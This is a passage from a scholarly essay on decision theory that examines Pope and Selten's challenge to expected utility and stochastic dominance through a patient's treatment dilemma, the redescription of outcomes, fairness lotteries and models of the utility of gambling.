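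Pope and Selten distrust axioms for a similar reason. An axiomatic theory starts from rules that preferences should obey and derives a formula from them. Pope and Selten object that this treats preferences as ready-made, as if people could look them up in a telephone book. They would rather study how a person arrives at a preference from the hopes, costs and plans involved in a particular decision. Pope (1998), in *Attractions to and repulsions from chance*, likewise emphasizes the psychological content of the theory's terms rather than its formal properties.

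Pope (2006) also argues, in *Multiple Periods Destroy the Axiomatic Base of Expected Utility Theory*, that extending the theory to several periods produces contradictions about what the chooser knows at a single moment. With Selten, she argues that the substitution axiom has no sensible meaning once every probability has a resolution time. The axiom concerns mixtures of two lotteries, say half and half. If a coin toss decided which lottery the person got, the toss would come before the lottery, so there would be two resolution times, and the axiom includes only one. They conclude that the "half" is just a coefficient, and that nobody has explained why a preference should respect it. A similar rule for baskets of goods would require a shopper to trade apples for pears at the same rate however many of each she had, which economists don't normally expect of a rational shopper.

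This complaint seems answerable. Someone could toss the coin in secret and announce everything at the end, which would give the mixture a clear meaning and a single resolution time. Pope and Selten have a better argument, an example that they think would count against the axiom even if its meaning were clear.

The open rule has some support as a description of how people decide. Pope and colleagues report that only 5 per cent of their participants combined considerations in the integrated, quantitative way that expected utility assumes. That doesn't show that the other 95 per cent decided well. Because the rule is open, SKAT alone rarely settles what to do. It is more a checklist of what to think about, and the person has to decide how much weight to give each item.

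### The patient with two possible fates

Selten wrote most of the joint paper and supplied its examples. In the most important one, a man learns that he has a very rare nerve disease. In 50 months he may go blind, he may lose his sense of balance completely, or he may suffer no harm. Nobody will know which for 46 months.

A treatment would remove the danger to his balance but raise his risk of blindness to 90 per cent. It is quick and not unpleasant, and his insurance covers it. His health over the fifty months will be the same whether or not he takes it. He has no other options.

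| | Blindness | Loss of balance | No harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 45% | 45% | 10% |
| Treatment | 90% | 0% | 10% |
| Imaginary option | 0% | 90% | 10% |

Pope and Selten include the imaginary option only to test the substitution axiom. Going without treatment is a half-and-half mixture of the imaginary option and the treatment. If the man would rather lose his balance than his sight, he prefers the imaginary option to the treatment. The axiom then requires him to prefer the mixture to the treatment as well, so he must refuse treatment.

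(The paper contains a slip at this point. Its list of outcomes puts blindness first and loss of balance second, while its table of probabilities labels them the other way round. The argument makes sense only with the table's labels.)

Pope and Selten first suppose that he finds the two fates equally bad. He then has a reason to take the treatment, because he would no longer have to wonder which of them was likely to happen. He could adjust emotionally to the likelier future and learn Braille without also having to work out how to live with no sense of balance.

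They then suppose he finds blindness slightly worse. He may still choose the treatment if he badly dislikes not knowing which fate to expect. They think this choice can be quite reasonable, and that the axiom therefore can't be a requirement of rationality.

The treatment would change how many possible bad futures he has to live with while he waits for the news. It would not make the news arrive sooner, and unknown odds do not explain his dislike, since he knows every probability in the table. An untreated man could delay his preparations until the news came, but he would then have only four months to learn Braille.

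### The same case as a test of dominance

Unlike the preferences Allais described, the patient's choice also bears on dominance. If blindness is the worse fate, the chances of reaching each level are these:

| | No harm | Loss of balance or better | Blindness or better |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 10% | 55% | 100% |
| Treatment | 10% | 10% | 100% |

Going without treatment gives him at least as high a chance at every level and a higher one in the middle. On the narrow description, it stochastically dominates the treatment. The patient who takes the treatment therefore violates dominance as well as the substitution axiom. (If he thought loss of balance the worse fate, the treatment would dominate, and there would be no conflict.)

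The result may not depend on Stochasticism, the assumption that probabilities capture everything relevant about a risk. Pope and Selten give only the odds, but in the simplest medical scenario, the treatment turns a threat to the patient's balance into a threat to his sight and changes nothing else. The states are then the courses the disease would take without treatment.

| | Would blind him (45%) | Would take his balance (45%) | Would do no harm (10%) |
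|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | Blindness | Loss of balance | No harm |
| Treatment | Blindness | Blindness | No harm |

In this story, refusing treatment dominates state by state. The treatment's only effect on his final condition is that he may go blind instead of losing his balance.

Some numbers show how much his secondary satisfactions would have to be worth. Let no harm have a utility of 100, loss of balance 22 and blindness 20. Without treatment, his expected utility is

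0.45 × 20 + 0.45 × 22 + 0.10 × 100 = 28.9.

With treatment, it is

0.90 × 20 + 0.10 × 100 = 28.

He should take the treatment if preparation and relief are worth more than 0.9 to him. That is a small benefit to expect from nearly four years of waiting, equal on this scale to cutting a 90 per cent risk of blindness by a little over one percentage point.

The figure is small because the two outcomes are almost equally bad. The gap between the options is always 0.45 times the difference in utility between loss of balance and blindness. If loss of balance had a utility of 60, the gap would be 18. Relief would then have to be worth as much as cutting his risk of blindness by 22.5 percentage points, and few people would think the treatment reasonable.

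Buchak's theory can't accommodate the patient's choice to accept treatment. For any risk attitude r, refusing treatment has a higher value than accepting it, by 2 × [r(0.55) − r(0.10)], which is positive because r rises with probability. For Rhoda, whose r squares each probability, the difference is 0.585. Caution about bad outcomes gives no reason to take the treatment, since the untreated man has the better spread of final results. Pope therefore wants to allow a choice that Buchak, a prominent critic of expected utility, rules out.

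SKAT also permits rules that violate dominance for reasons unrelated to secondary satisfactions. If the patient looked only at the worst outcome, he would be indifferent between the options, because either could leave him blind. But the calculation above uses plain probabilities as weights, so only the preparation and relief can reverse the ranking.

### Where the extra value could come from

Suppose first that dreading two fates instead of one is worse for him by 0.03 a month. Over 46 months this adds up to 1.38, and the treatment is worth taking. If the doctors could give him the news after 30 months, the total would be 0.9 and he would be indifferent. If they could tell him sooner than that, he should refuse the treatment. Shortening the wait tests his case in the same way as the translator's.

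Now suppose he feels no dread, so that only the material effects matter. Braille lessons during the wait would make blindness 3 points less bad, but the effort would make him 1 point worse off whether or not he goes blind. Balance exercises would take the same effort and make loss of balance 3 points less bad.

- If he takes the treatment, he needs only the Braille. The lessons add 0.9 × 3 − 1 = 1.7, which brings him to 29.7.
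- If he refuses it, he should prepare for both fates. Each kind of preparation adds 0.45 × 3 − 1 = 0.35, which brings him to 29.6.

The treatment is slightly better because with it he is twice as likely to need the Braille. The untreated man could take the same lessons, but they would be wasted if he lost his balance and kept his sight. The material benefits alone can justify the treatment only if blindness with preparation is better than loss of balance without it. Here the two are worth 23 and 22 before he counts the effort. If lessons improved blindness by less than 2 points, the material benefits would not be enough.

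Feelings may also count against treatment. An untreated man has a 55 per cent chance of keeping his sight, and he might enjoy that hope for four years, like the buyer of Pope and Selten's lottery ticket. The theory can therefore justify either choice, so someone advising the patient would have to find out what the wait would be like for him.

### Three claims about the patient

The example could support three different claims: that secondary satisfactions exist, that a rational person may count them, and that counting them refutes dominance.

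The existence of secondary satisfactions is hard to deny. Although the patient is imaginary and can't be evidence of them, real people do worry about test results and turn down leases because they don't know their income. Pope and colleagues report from experiments and questionnaires that these satisfactions influenced 80 per cent of their subjects. Even if that figure is too high, a critic of Pope would do better to concede that such satisfactions exist.

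Whether a person may rationally count these satisfactions is more contentious. Pope, Leitner and Leopold-Wildburger (2007), in *The Knowledge Ahead Approach to Risk*, hold that anticipated worries and thrills both do and should influence decisions. Pope (2001), in *Evidence of Deliberate Violations of Dominance Due to Secondary Satisfaction*, reports that none of 95 highly educated people clearly supported always following stochastic dominance. Counting material satisfactions is easy to defend, since nobody thinks it irrational to care about wasted effort or a lost loan. Pope and Selten defend counting emotional ones by pointing out that worry and hope are part of a person's wellbeing, and that people who feel too little fear take foolhardy risks.

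Faria (2016), in *Time, Hope, and Independence*, adds a more general reason. If decision theory judges only how well people pursue what they want, it has no grounds for calling a taste for certainty irrational. Faria also argues that hope and certainty belong to an option as a whole, because they arise only from all its possible outcomes together. The simplest argument for dominance assumes that every reason for choosing an option comes from what it leads to in some state. If Faria is right, the patient's dread is a reason that this argument leaves out.

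On the other side, Bradley, in *Chance as a Guide to Life*, defends the rule that when two options have the same two possible outcomes, a person should choose the one with the higher chance of the better outcome. Bradley derives stochastic dominance from this rule and some weak conditions on choice. A simpler version of the patient's problem shows how awkward the rule is to reject. Suppose he is certain to suffer either blindness or loss of balance, and would prefer loss of balance. With the treatment, he has a 99 per cent chance of blindness and a 1 per cent chance of loss of balance. Without it, the chances are even. If he takes the treatment because he can't bear not knowing, he cuts his chance of the outcome he prefers from 50 per cent to 1 per cent.

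If he learned the result tomorrow, with no time to prepare in either case, his choice would look absurd. With a wait of nearly four years, it seems understandable, though one might still advise him to see a counsellor before he gives up a good chance of keeping his sight. The example excludes that option, so the advice doesn't show that his dread should count for nothing.

The patient's preference also doesn't require him to value probabilities for their own sake. In *How Valuable are Chances?*, Stefánsson and Bradley examine what they call Chance Neutrality, the thesis that if something is true, how likely it was to be true should make no practical difference. They prove that Chance Neutrality and the rule that a person's degrees of belief should match the known chances together imply the central principle of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory. The patient seems to reject Chance Neutrality,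 because he would rather go blind after a 90 per cent risk than after a 45 per cent one. But his reason is what the higher risk allowed him to do and feel beforehand. If he were unconscious for the whole fifty months, he would have no reason to take the treatment. The example therefore supports counting the effects of living with a risk, which is a more modest position than valuing chances as such.

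Whether counting these effects refutes dominance depends on how fully the table describes each outcome. Anyone who accepts the patient's reasons must agree that dominance fails as a rule for comparing lists of final results. A doctor who had only those lists would wrongly advise him to refuse the treatment. But on a full description, "blind, after four years of Braille lessons" is a different outcome from "blind and unprepared". Pope and Selten allow that what counts as a primary satisfaction depends partly on how much detail the model includes. Every number in the Braille calculation can be assigned to an outcome described this fully. Ordinary expected utility then recommends the treatment, so the treatment can't be dominated on that description.

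In the full title of *The riskless utility mapping of expected utility* (2005), Pope extends the charge to all theories that impose dominance and alleges that they can't include loans and commitments, even with fully described decision trees. To establish this stronger conclusion, she would need a satisfaction that nobody could write into an outcome. The patient's dread is a better candidate than his Braille lessons, because it comes from facing two terrible possible fates at once, though he will suffer at most one of them.

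## The middle position: describe outcomes fully and keep the principle

A defender of dominance can accept everything Pope and Selten suppose about the patient and still deny that he breaks the rule. If four years of fear and preparation matter to him, "blind" does not fully describe what might happen to him. The defender expects the violation to disappear once the table of outcomes includes the fear, the relief and the lessons.

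It does disappear, for example, in the version of the case where he feels no dread and only the lessons matter. He learns Braille if he accepts the treatment and prepares for both outcomes if he refuses it. The columns are again the courses the disease would take without treatment, and the numbers are the utilities from before. Each course of lessons adds 3 if he needs it and subtracts 1 whether he needs it or not.

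| | Would blind him | Would take his balance | Would do no harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | Blind, with Braille and wasted exercises (21) | No balance, with exercises and wasted Braille (23) | Unharmed, after two courses (98) |
| Treatment | Blind, with Braille (22) | Blind, with Braille (22) | Unharmed, after one course (99) |

On the narrow description, refusing was at least as good in every column. On the full description, the treatment is a point better in the first and last columns and a point worse in the middle one, so neither option dominates state by state. Neither stochastically dominates the other either, because he is certain to get at least 22 with the treatment but has a better chance of at least 23 if he refuses.

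Dread has a similar effect, but it lowers every cell in a row by the same amount. Suppose he takes no lessons, and fearing two fates instead of one over the whole wait lowers the value of refusing by d. Refusing then gives 20 − d, 22 − d and 100 − d, against 20, 20 and 100 for the treatment. Refusing dominates if d is zero, neither option dominates if d is between 0 and 2, and the treatment dominates if d is 2 or more. A fuller description of the outcomes can therefore reverse a dominance verdict as well as cancel it.

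The same move works for anyone who weights outcomes by their plain probabilities. Because the probabilities add up to one, the satisfactions of the wait can go inside the sum in Pope and Selten's formula:

U = Σ p(x) × [v₁ + w₁(p) + v₂(x) + w₂(x, p)].

The term in square brackets is now the utility of a fully described outcome, and the whole sum is an expected utility. On this view, Pope has identified goods and harms that economists leave out of their tables, but the rule for using the tables is sound.

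However, p is now part of the outcome's description, so "unharmed" is a different outcome for each set of odds the man might have faced. Most of the difficulties with the middle position come from this.

### How much can go into an outcome?

Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, trace this kind of reply back at least to 1968, when the decision theorist Howard Raiffa considered it as an answer to Allais and complained that zero would no longer be the same as zero. Tversky generalized the complaint in 1975. He wrote that if nothing constrains the description, one can always interpret the consequences so that they satisfy the axioms, and "the theory becomes empty from both descriptive and normative standpoints".

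The market trader example shows how this would happen to dominance. Suppose she books the open pitch, which the covered pitch dominates. Someone who wants to excuse her can add "and she booked the open pitch" to every cell of that row and claim she values this at £100. The open pitch is now worth £400, £250 and £120, against £300, £250 and £100 for the covered one, so it dominates. Anyone free to invent preferences can do this for any choice, so no choice would violate the principle and it could not guide decisions.

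*Why MEU?*, the chapter of Schwarz's textbook that defends maximising expected utility, accepts that every pattern of behaviour fits some possible desire. It argues that this doesn't make the theory worthless, because we often have independent evidence of what people want. For example, we know that players at a world chess championship want to win, and we can check their moves against that. This seems a good answer for someone who wants to explain behaviour. It is less useful to a trader who wants advice, since learning that a trader with odd tastes would be right to book the open pitch doesn't help her.

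The philosopher John Broome proposes a constraint that could help her. Under his rule, two outcomes are different if and only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one of them. Faria, who opposes redescription in cases like Allais's, considers Broome's version of it the most defensible. "Blind, with Braille" and "blind, without Braille" are different outcomes under this rule, because there is an obvious reason to prefer the first. Booking the open pitch for its own sake doesn't make an outcome different unless someone can explain what is good about it.

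How much Broome's rule excludes depends on what "rational" means. Baccelli and Mongin distinguish a thin sense, in which preferences need only cohere with the agent's other desires and beliefs, from a thick sense, in which the desires themselves need a justification. The rule would exclude very little in the thin sense, because the trader's odd liking may cohere with everything else she wants. In the thick sense it would exclude the odd liking, but someone would also have to decide whether the patient's dread is justified, and decision theorists have mostly avoided such judgements.

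The philosopher James Dreier raises a different problem, that a reason an agent could have had may not be one she did have. Suppose a mother with a single treat prefers tossing a coin to giving it to either child, but only because she is confused, and she never thinks about fairness. Fairness would make it rational to prefer the toss, so Broome's rule would add fairness to her decision table and hide the mistake she made.

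Buchak formulates two alternatives that depend on the actual agent's attitudes. The first distinguishes outcomes when the agent in fact prefers one to the other, and the second distinguishes them when they differ in some property she wants or wants to avoid. Baccelli and Mongin think the first is the best of the three rules, but they doubt that anyone could apply it to Allais's problem. A person may say that she avoided the gamble because she would have regretted losing, but it doesn't follow that she treats winning nothing with regret and winning nothing without it as different outcomes.

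The patient's account is easier to check because other people can see whether he takes Braille lessons. If he insisted on the treatment even though the news was due tomorrow, we would have a reason to remove the dread from his decision table.

### Filling in the whole table

Baccelli and Mongin also complain that people who redescribe outcomes tend to stop as soon as the violation disappears. Their example is a version of Allais's problem with an urn of 100 balls and prizes in millions of francs.

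| | Balls 1–10 | Ball 11 | Balls 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| B | 500 | 0 | 100 |
| C | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| D | 500 | 0 | 0 |

Allais's agent prefers A to B and D to C. The usual redescription adds regret to the zero in row B, since ball 11 would have paid her 100 under A, and adds none to the zero on ball 11 in row D. But someone prone to regret would also regret choosing A if ball 7 came up, because she would have missed 500. After regret has gone into every cell where it belongs, the two choices look identical. The safer option falls short by 400 on balls 1 to 10, the riskier one falls short by 100 on ball 11, and there is no difference elsewhere. A rule that measures regret ball by ball must therefore favour the safer option in both choices or in neither. (Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden's theory of regret can produce Allais's pattern, but only by assuming that the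 two options depend on separate draws.)

Disappointment does better. Here the agent compares what she got with what the same option could have paid on other balls. Let her utility equal the prize in millions, reduced by a further 1.09 for each million by which she falls short of the option's average. A is worth 100 and B is worth 99.65, while C is worth 0.33 and D is worth 0.95, so she has Allais's preferences. Baccelli and Mongin derive the same pattern from a simplified version of a 1988 theory by David Bell, but they look only at each option's worst result, which seems to be a slip. That method would favour C over D, because C's worst result is 11 below its average and D's is 50 below. Weighting the shortfalls by probability, as above, gives the pattern they want. Baccelli and Mongin conclude that a worked-out theory of these feelings can either explain Allais's preferences or save the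 sure-thing principle, but not both.

This woman's other choices matter for dominance. Suppose she is offered a free ticket with a 5 per cent chance of 100 million and a 95 per cent chance of nothing. Its average payment is 5 million, but expected disappointment subtracts 0.95 × 5 × 1.09, or about 5.18 million. The ticket is therefore worth −0.18 million to her, and she turns it down.

If only money counts, accepting the ticket dominates refusing it. On a full description it doesn't, because "nothing, and disappointed" is worse than "nothing". So on the middle position, neither she nor the patient violates the principle. Many people who sympathise with him will be less comfortable about her, but it is hard to treat the two differently and stay consistent. If her disappointment would really be that bad, she has a reason to stay out of the draw. The principle can still guide her, though. If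 a friend could enter her in the draw without telling her, and tell her only if she won, that would dominate refusing the ticket even on the full description.

### Fairness as a second test

In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond raised a problem with the same structure that doesn't involve fear or disappointment. Bradley and Stefánsson (2015), in *Counterfactual Desirability*, present it as a choice about a kidney. Ann and Bob need the hospital's only kidney equally badly and have equal rights to it. Most of us would rather the hospital held a fair lottery than gave the kidney to one of them without one.

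If the only outcomes are "Ann gets it" and "Bob gets it", no utilities fit this preference, because the value of the lottery is the average of the values of the two outcomes, and an average can't be higher than both. The preference also conflicts with dominance. If the two outcomes are equally good, giving the kidney to Ann is at least as good as the lottery however the coin lands, so the lottery can't be better. Diamond responded by giving up dominance for decisions about how to distribute goods.

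The conflict is sharper for the mother in Machina's example, who slightly prefers that Ben get the treat. On the narrow table, giving it to Ben is better than the toss on heads and just as good on tails. To redescribe the outcomes, suppose that giving Ben the treat outright is worth 10 to her, giving it to Abbie outright is worth 9, and a fair procedure adds f to either value.

| | Heads | Tails |
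|---|---|---|
| Give it to Ben | Ben gets it by her decision (10) | Ben gets it by her decision (10) |
| Toss a coin | Abbie gets it fairly (9 + f) | Ben gets it fairly (10 + f) |

She should toss if f is more than 0.5. If f is 1 or more, tossing dominates. The fuller table also explains why she stops after one toss. On the narrow description, when the coin comes up heads she still has a treat to allocate and still prefers tossing to deciding, so she would toss again. On the fuller description, she has already been fair, and a second toss would cheat Abbie.

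Unlike dread, fairness may be something nobody experiences. *Why MEU?* extends the point to risk with a version of Allais's problem in which the draw takes place after the agent's death, the money goes to her children, and nobody tells them about the gamble. No one will be frustrated, yet she may still prefer the predictable option. The chapter therefore suggests including "incurred avoidable risk" in the description of the outcome. The patient's case doesn't require this, because his reasons all concern what he will feel and be able to do while he waits.

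There is also a fairness argument for keeping the narrow table and rejecting dominance. Suppose an official can either give Ann and Bob 4 units of some benefit each, or toss a coin and give the winner 10 units and the loser nothing.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed shares | Ann 4, Bob 4 | Ann 4, Bob 4 |
| Coin toss | Ann 10, Bob 0 | Ann 0, Bob 10 |

If the official cares enough about equality, she will judge the fixed shares better in both columns, so by dominance she should choose them. But Ann and Bob would both prefer the toss, which gives each of them 5 units on average. On heads, she favours equal shares for Bob's sake, because he would otherwise get nothing. Yet Bob would want her to ignore that reason, since ignoring it raises his prospects from 4 to 5. The same is true of Ann on tails. It seems reasonable for the official to disregard a consideration based on someone's interests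 when doing so makes that person better off overall. Dominance doesn't allow this, because she has to rank the outcomes in each column first.

A defender can redescribe this case too. "Ten for Ann and nothing for Bob, after a gamble they both wanted" may be better than equal shares, in which case the fixed shares don't dominate. I think this is the right description. But the argument for dominance started from a separate ranking of the results in each column, and here the official can't rank the results on heads without looking at what would have happened on tails.

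### Putting what might have happened into the theory

Bradley and Stefánsson want to allow for this dependence. They contrast their view with that of the economist Paul Samuelson, who defended independence by arguing that since a coin can't land both heads and tails, the choice between two results on heads shouldn't be "contaminated" by the choice between two results on tails. Bradley and Stefánsson call the idea behind his argument *ethical actualism*, the view that only what actually happens affects how desirable things are.

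They reject ethical actualism because of cases like the kidney example. Compare two situations in which Ann receives the kidney. In one, Bob would have received it if the coin had landed the other way, and in the other he never had a chance. What happens to Ann and Bob is the same in both, but most people find the first situation less bad.

To represent this, they extend the decision theory of the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. Jeffrey assigns a desirability to any proposition, including a proposition that someone performs a certain act. It is the average desirability of the possible worlds in which the proposition is true, weighted by how probable each world is if the proposition is true:

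Des(A) = Σ Des(w) × P(w | A).

Bradley and Stefánsson add propositions about what would have happened, such as "if the coin had landed tails, Bob would have received the kidney". These propositions can affect how desirable a world is, so the lottery can be more desirable than either direct gift. The hospital still maximises a quantity, but it is no longer an expected utility in the sense of Savage or von Neumann and Morgenstern.

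They also show that ethical actualism is a different assumption from *separability*, their single name for the sure-thing principle and independence. Expected utility requires both assumptions, and they are enough for it when added to Jeffrey's other assumptions. Since they find both unreasonable as demands on an agent's attitudes, they conclude that rationality doesn't require anyone to maximise expected utility. They add that Buchak's theory can't explain the preference for a kidney lottery, because under that theory a lottery is never better than all of its prizes.

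For dominance, the result is close to the middle position. Each of their worlds is a very full description that includes facts about lost chances, so a comparison that lists only who gets the kidney is incomplete. The overlap is perhaps not surprising, since Mongin and Baccelli (2020), in *Expected Utility Theory, Jeffrey's Decision Theory, and the Paradoxes*, find that Bradley's 2017 book by and large endorses redescribing outcomes. The main difference is technical, in that Savage separates outcomes from states and lets any outcome go with any state, while Jeffrey does not.

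### Outcomes that no act could produce

Savage's theory derives an agent's probabilities and utilities from her preferences among acts, and it counts every assignment of outcomes to states as an act. With three states and four outcomes, there are 4³ = 64 acts, and for any two of them, the agent must prefer one or be indifferent. This requirement is fairly harmless if the outcomes are sums of money.

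Including the risk in the descriptions of outcomes causes a problem in Savage's theory. Suppose two of the patient's possible outcomes are "blind, having had only blindness to fear" and "no balance, having had two fates to fear". Savage's theory includes an act that gives him the first if the disease would have blinded him and the second if it would have taken his balance. No treatment could do this, because he doesn't learn which state holds until the forty-sixth month, so his fears during the wait must be the same in both. It is unclear what it would mean to prefer this act to another.

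*Why MEU?* finds the same difficulty in von Neumann's method of measuring utility, which relies on how an agent ranks lotteries between outcomes. If the mother cares about fairness, her outcomes include Abbie getting the treat without any chance process and Ben getting it without one. A lottery between these outcomes would be a chance process whose result no chance process produced, which is logically impossible. The chapter considers this a real loss, because it removes a popular way to define utility and a popular argument for maximising its expected value.

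In *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971* (1987), Aumann raised a related objection, that Savage's theory permits nonsensical acts, such as one that gives you sunshine if it rains and rain otherwise. Schipper (2016) quotes the remark in *A Note on States and Acts in Theories of Decision under Uncertainty* and thinks that Savage may have alluded to the problem in 1954, though not clearly.

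People can have preferences about many acts they will never be able to perform, and one might defend Savage on that basis. The freelance translator, for example, can easily compare her real fees with one that no client would ever pay. But she can't make sense of having been certain all along to receive a fee that she might not have received.

Schipper shows that the difficulty arises even with plain sums of money if the states are detailed enough. Suppose someone can own a firm or not, and each choice may bring $100 or nothing. If each state specifies what both choices would bring, there are four possible states.

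| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own | $100 | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| Don't own | $100 | $0 | $100 | $0 |

Savage's framework contains 2⁴ = 16 acts here, but only four are coherent, because state 1 always pays $100 and state 4 always pays nothing. Even "$100 whatever happens" is incoherent, although decision theorists rely heavily on such constant acts to identify attitudes to risk. Schipper considers leaving out the awkward states, restricting the theory to coherent acts, and tolerating incoherent ones. He finds that each option limits what we can learn about an agent's beliefs from her choices. *States and Contingencies* (Gilboa, Minardi and colleagues, 2020) instead replaces states with "contingencies", which need not resolve every uncertainty, so that preferences among the resulting acts are observable at least in principle.

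I don't think this objection weakens dominance much. The patient's table has two rows, and he can actually choose either. To see whether one row dominates the other, he only has to rank the outcomes within each column, so he doesn't need an opinion about the impossible acts. The objection threatens the theorems that derive expected utility from preferences, but a person can accept dominance without relying on them.

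Describing outcomes fully poses slightly more of a problem for stochastic dominance, because the argument for it replaces one lottery with another that has the same prizes on different tickets. The same outcomes remain possible after the prizes move if their descriptions include only the odds and when the person learns the result. But regret depends on what a rival option would have paid on the same ticket, so if the descriptions include it, the two lotteries may no longer offer the same outcomes.

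This also answers Pope's charge that theories which impose dominance can't include loans and commitments, even with full descriptions. The translator's lease and the patient's lessons fit easily into their tables. The patient's dread does too, although each cell must then refer to the risks of the whole row.

### What the principle still excludes

Baccelli and Mongin also object that redescription saves an axiom only by preventing it from applying. Once an outcome that two acts shared is redescribed as two different outcomes, the sure-thing principle no longer applies to the case. They would prefer a redescribed principle to require the puzzling preference rather than merely allow it.

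Dominance is in a better position because it doesn't need shared outcomes. It needs only a ranking within each column, and outcomes can still be ranked when they are described in more detail. In some cases it even meets their higher standard. If fairness is worth 1 or more to the mother, dominance requires her to toss the coin, and if dread makes the patient worse off by 2 or more, dominance requires him to take the treatment.

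The patient's material case shows how much the principle can still exclude. So far he has prepared for every fate he might face. He could also skip some of the lessons, which gives him these plans:

| | Would blind him | Would take his balance | Would do no harm | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment, Braille | 22 | 22 | 99 | 29.7 |
| Treatment, no lessons | 20 | 20 | 100 | 28.0 |
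| No treatment, both courses | 21 | 23 | 98 | 29.6 |
| No treatment, Braille only | 22 | 21 | 99 | 29.25 |
| No treatment, exercises only | 19 | 24 | 99 | 29.25 |
| No treatment, no lessons | 20 | 22 | 100 | 28.9 |

Dominance rules out two of the six options without any need for probabilities. If he isn't going to take any lessons, he shouldn't take the treatment, because refusing it is equally good in two columns and better in the middle one. If he is going to learn only Braille, he should take the treatment, because it ensures that Braille is useful whenever the disease harms him.

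The principle leaves him with four plans and doesn't determine which is best. This typically happens when outcomes are described more fully. Each new consideration tends to make one option better than another in some column where it used to be worse, so fewer options dominate others, and the principle becomes more reliable but is useful less often.

The middle position also depends more on the person who writes the table. Dietrich calls it a widely recognised problem that Savage's framework relies on sophisticated and stable concepts of outcomes and states. Ideally, outcomes capture everything that ultimately matters, but few real agents could list all of that before they choose. The patient may not know how the wait will feel. His doctor may know more from other patients, but can't decide for him how much that feeling matters.

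The description of outcomes should probably start from the agent's own concerns, since it is her choice, but her word alone shouldn't settle it. The safest practice is to write the description before anyone knows which option it will favour, and to give each concern the same weight wherever it occurs. The disappointed woman would then have to accept what her feelings imply about free lottery tickets as well as about Allais's urn. Sometimes the agent will still sincerely report a concern that nobody can test. Dominance can't settle those cases, and Broome's rule settles them only for people who already agree about which concerns are reasonable.

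Faria and Schwarz differ on where to put the complexity. Faria would rather keep the outcomes simple and add structure to the model, because hope is easy to overlook when it is hidden in a huge list of consequences. Faria concedes that no argument can show redescription to be wholly mistaken, and compares the two approaches case by case. Schwarz leans toward keeping the simple rule of expected utility and developing models that restrict the utility function. He cites Richard Pettigrew's 2015 demonstration that Buchak's theory can take this form. Mongin and Baccelli consider it "utterly unpractical" to model regret in this way, and Schwarz allows that they may be right.

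## Formal models that put a value on certainty, gambling or timing

A formula that replaces longer outcome descriptions, as Faria would prefer, has to specify how much a risk displeases or pleases the person who bears it. Economists have written several such formulas, and for each we can check whether following it ever means choosing an option that is dominated when outcomes are described narrowly.

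If only the patient's final health counts, refusing the treatment dominates accepting it. Any formula that satisfies dominance under that description must therefore rank refusing higher, however it accounts for hope and dread. It remains open how much weight a formula can give to such feelings before it starts to rank dominated options above the options that dominate them.

If feelings about risk lower the value of any risky option by a fixed amount, a person can choose a dominated option. Suppose someone values each pound at 1 unit, and bearing any risk lowers an option's value to her by 5 units. A lottery with a 99 per cent chance of £100 and a 1 per cent chance of £101 pays £100.01 on average, so it is worth 95.01 units to her. She prefers £100 for certain, which is worth 100 units, even though the lottery can't pay less and might pay more.

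### The utility of gambling

For over a century economists have alluded to a "utility of gambling", an intrinsic liking or dislike of risk, but have rarely modelled it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern wrote in 1944 that the idea could not be formulated without contradiction at their level of analysis. In *The Utility of Gambling Reconsidered*, Diecidue, Schmidt and Wakker (2004) suggest that von Neumann and Morgenstern may have foreseen a conflict with a principle as basic as stochastic dominance.

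A model of this kind needs restrictions, because if the value placed on avoiding a gamble can vary freely with both the gamble and the sure alternative, the model fits every set of preferences, even circular ones. Diecidue and colleagues therefore give each outcome two values. An outcome x is worth v(x) if the person is certain to get it, and u(x) if it is one prize among several. The person ranks gambles by the expected value of u, as in ordinary expected utility. The benefit of certainty is v(x) − u(x), which for the translator choosing between fees was £800, the value of signing her lease at once.

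They prove that a person with such preferences obeys stochastic dominance only if certainty has no special value for her. The proof is short.

1. Take an outcome x and a better one, y. A gamble that gives y with probability p and x otherwise dominates x for certain, so dominance requires its value, p·u(y) + (1 − p)·u(x), to be greater than v(x).
2. As p shrinks towards zero, the gamble's value approaches u(x). So v(x) can't be greater than u(x).
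3. Now take an outcome z that is worse than x. By the same reasoning, x for certain must beat every gamble between z and x, so v(x) can't be less than u(x).
4. The two values are therefore equal. (The best and worst possible outcomes need a small extra step, because each has a neighbour on only one side.)

The result also holds if the person ranks risky gambles by a rank-dependent theory such as Quiggin's, so it doesn't depend on expected utility.

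A liking for risk, like a dislike of it, can lead people to choose a dominated option. Diecidue and colleagues mention roulette players who bet equal stakes on odd and even. A player who puts £1 on each loses £2 if the ball lands on zero, a 1 in 37 chance, and otherwise breaks even. If the excitement is worth £1 to her, the bet is worth about 95p after the expected loss, so she prefers it to keeping her money.

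Diecidue and colleagues conclude that if rationality requires dominance, their model can only describe how people choose. They make an exception for concrete burdens. A risky deal may need a contract that a sure payment doesn't, or someone may want to settle her plans now and stop thinking about small uncertain gains. They find it plausible that such a person takes the sure sum and violates dominance "defined in a narrow sense". The translator's lease is a burden of this type.

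The model still cannot account for the patient's choice. Both of his options are risky, and the model applies ordinary expected utility to every choice between two risks. His dread depended on how many terrible outcomes he faced, but the model distinguishes only between some risk and none.

Bleichrodt and Schmidt's *A Context-Dependent Model of the Gambling Effect* keeps dominance but gives up transitivity. In the model, a person uses one utility function to compare two risky options and another to compare a pair that includes a certain option. Suppose she compares two gambles by their average payment, but uses the average square root of the payments when one option is a sure sum. Her three options are a coin toss for £100 or nothing, a coin toss for £81 or £9, and £30 for certain.

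- She prefers the first toss to the second, because it pays £50 on average against £45.
- She prefers the second toss to the £30, because the average square root is 6 against about 5.5.
- She prefers the £30 to the first toss, because the first toss has an average square root of only 5.

Her preferences are circular, like those of the professor whose dean charged her for each change of contract. Bleichrodt and Schmidt prove that when the two functions rank outcomes in the same order, the preferences are free of cycles only if they fit ordinary expected utility. They present the model mainly as a description of behaviour, because most people regard circular preferences as irrational.

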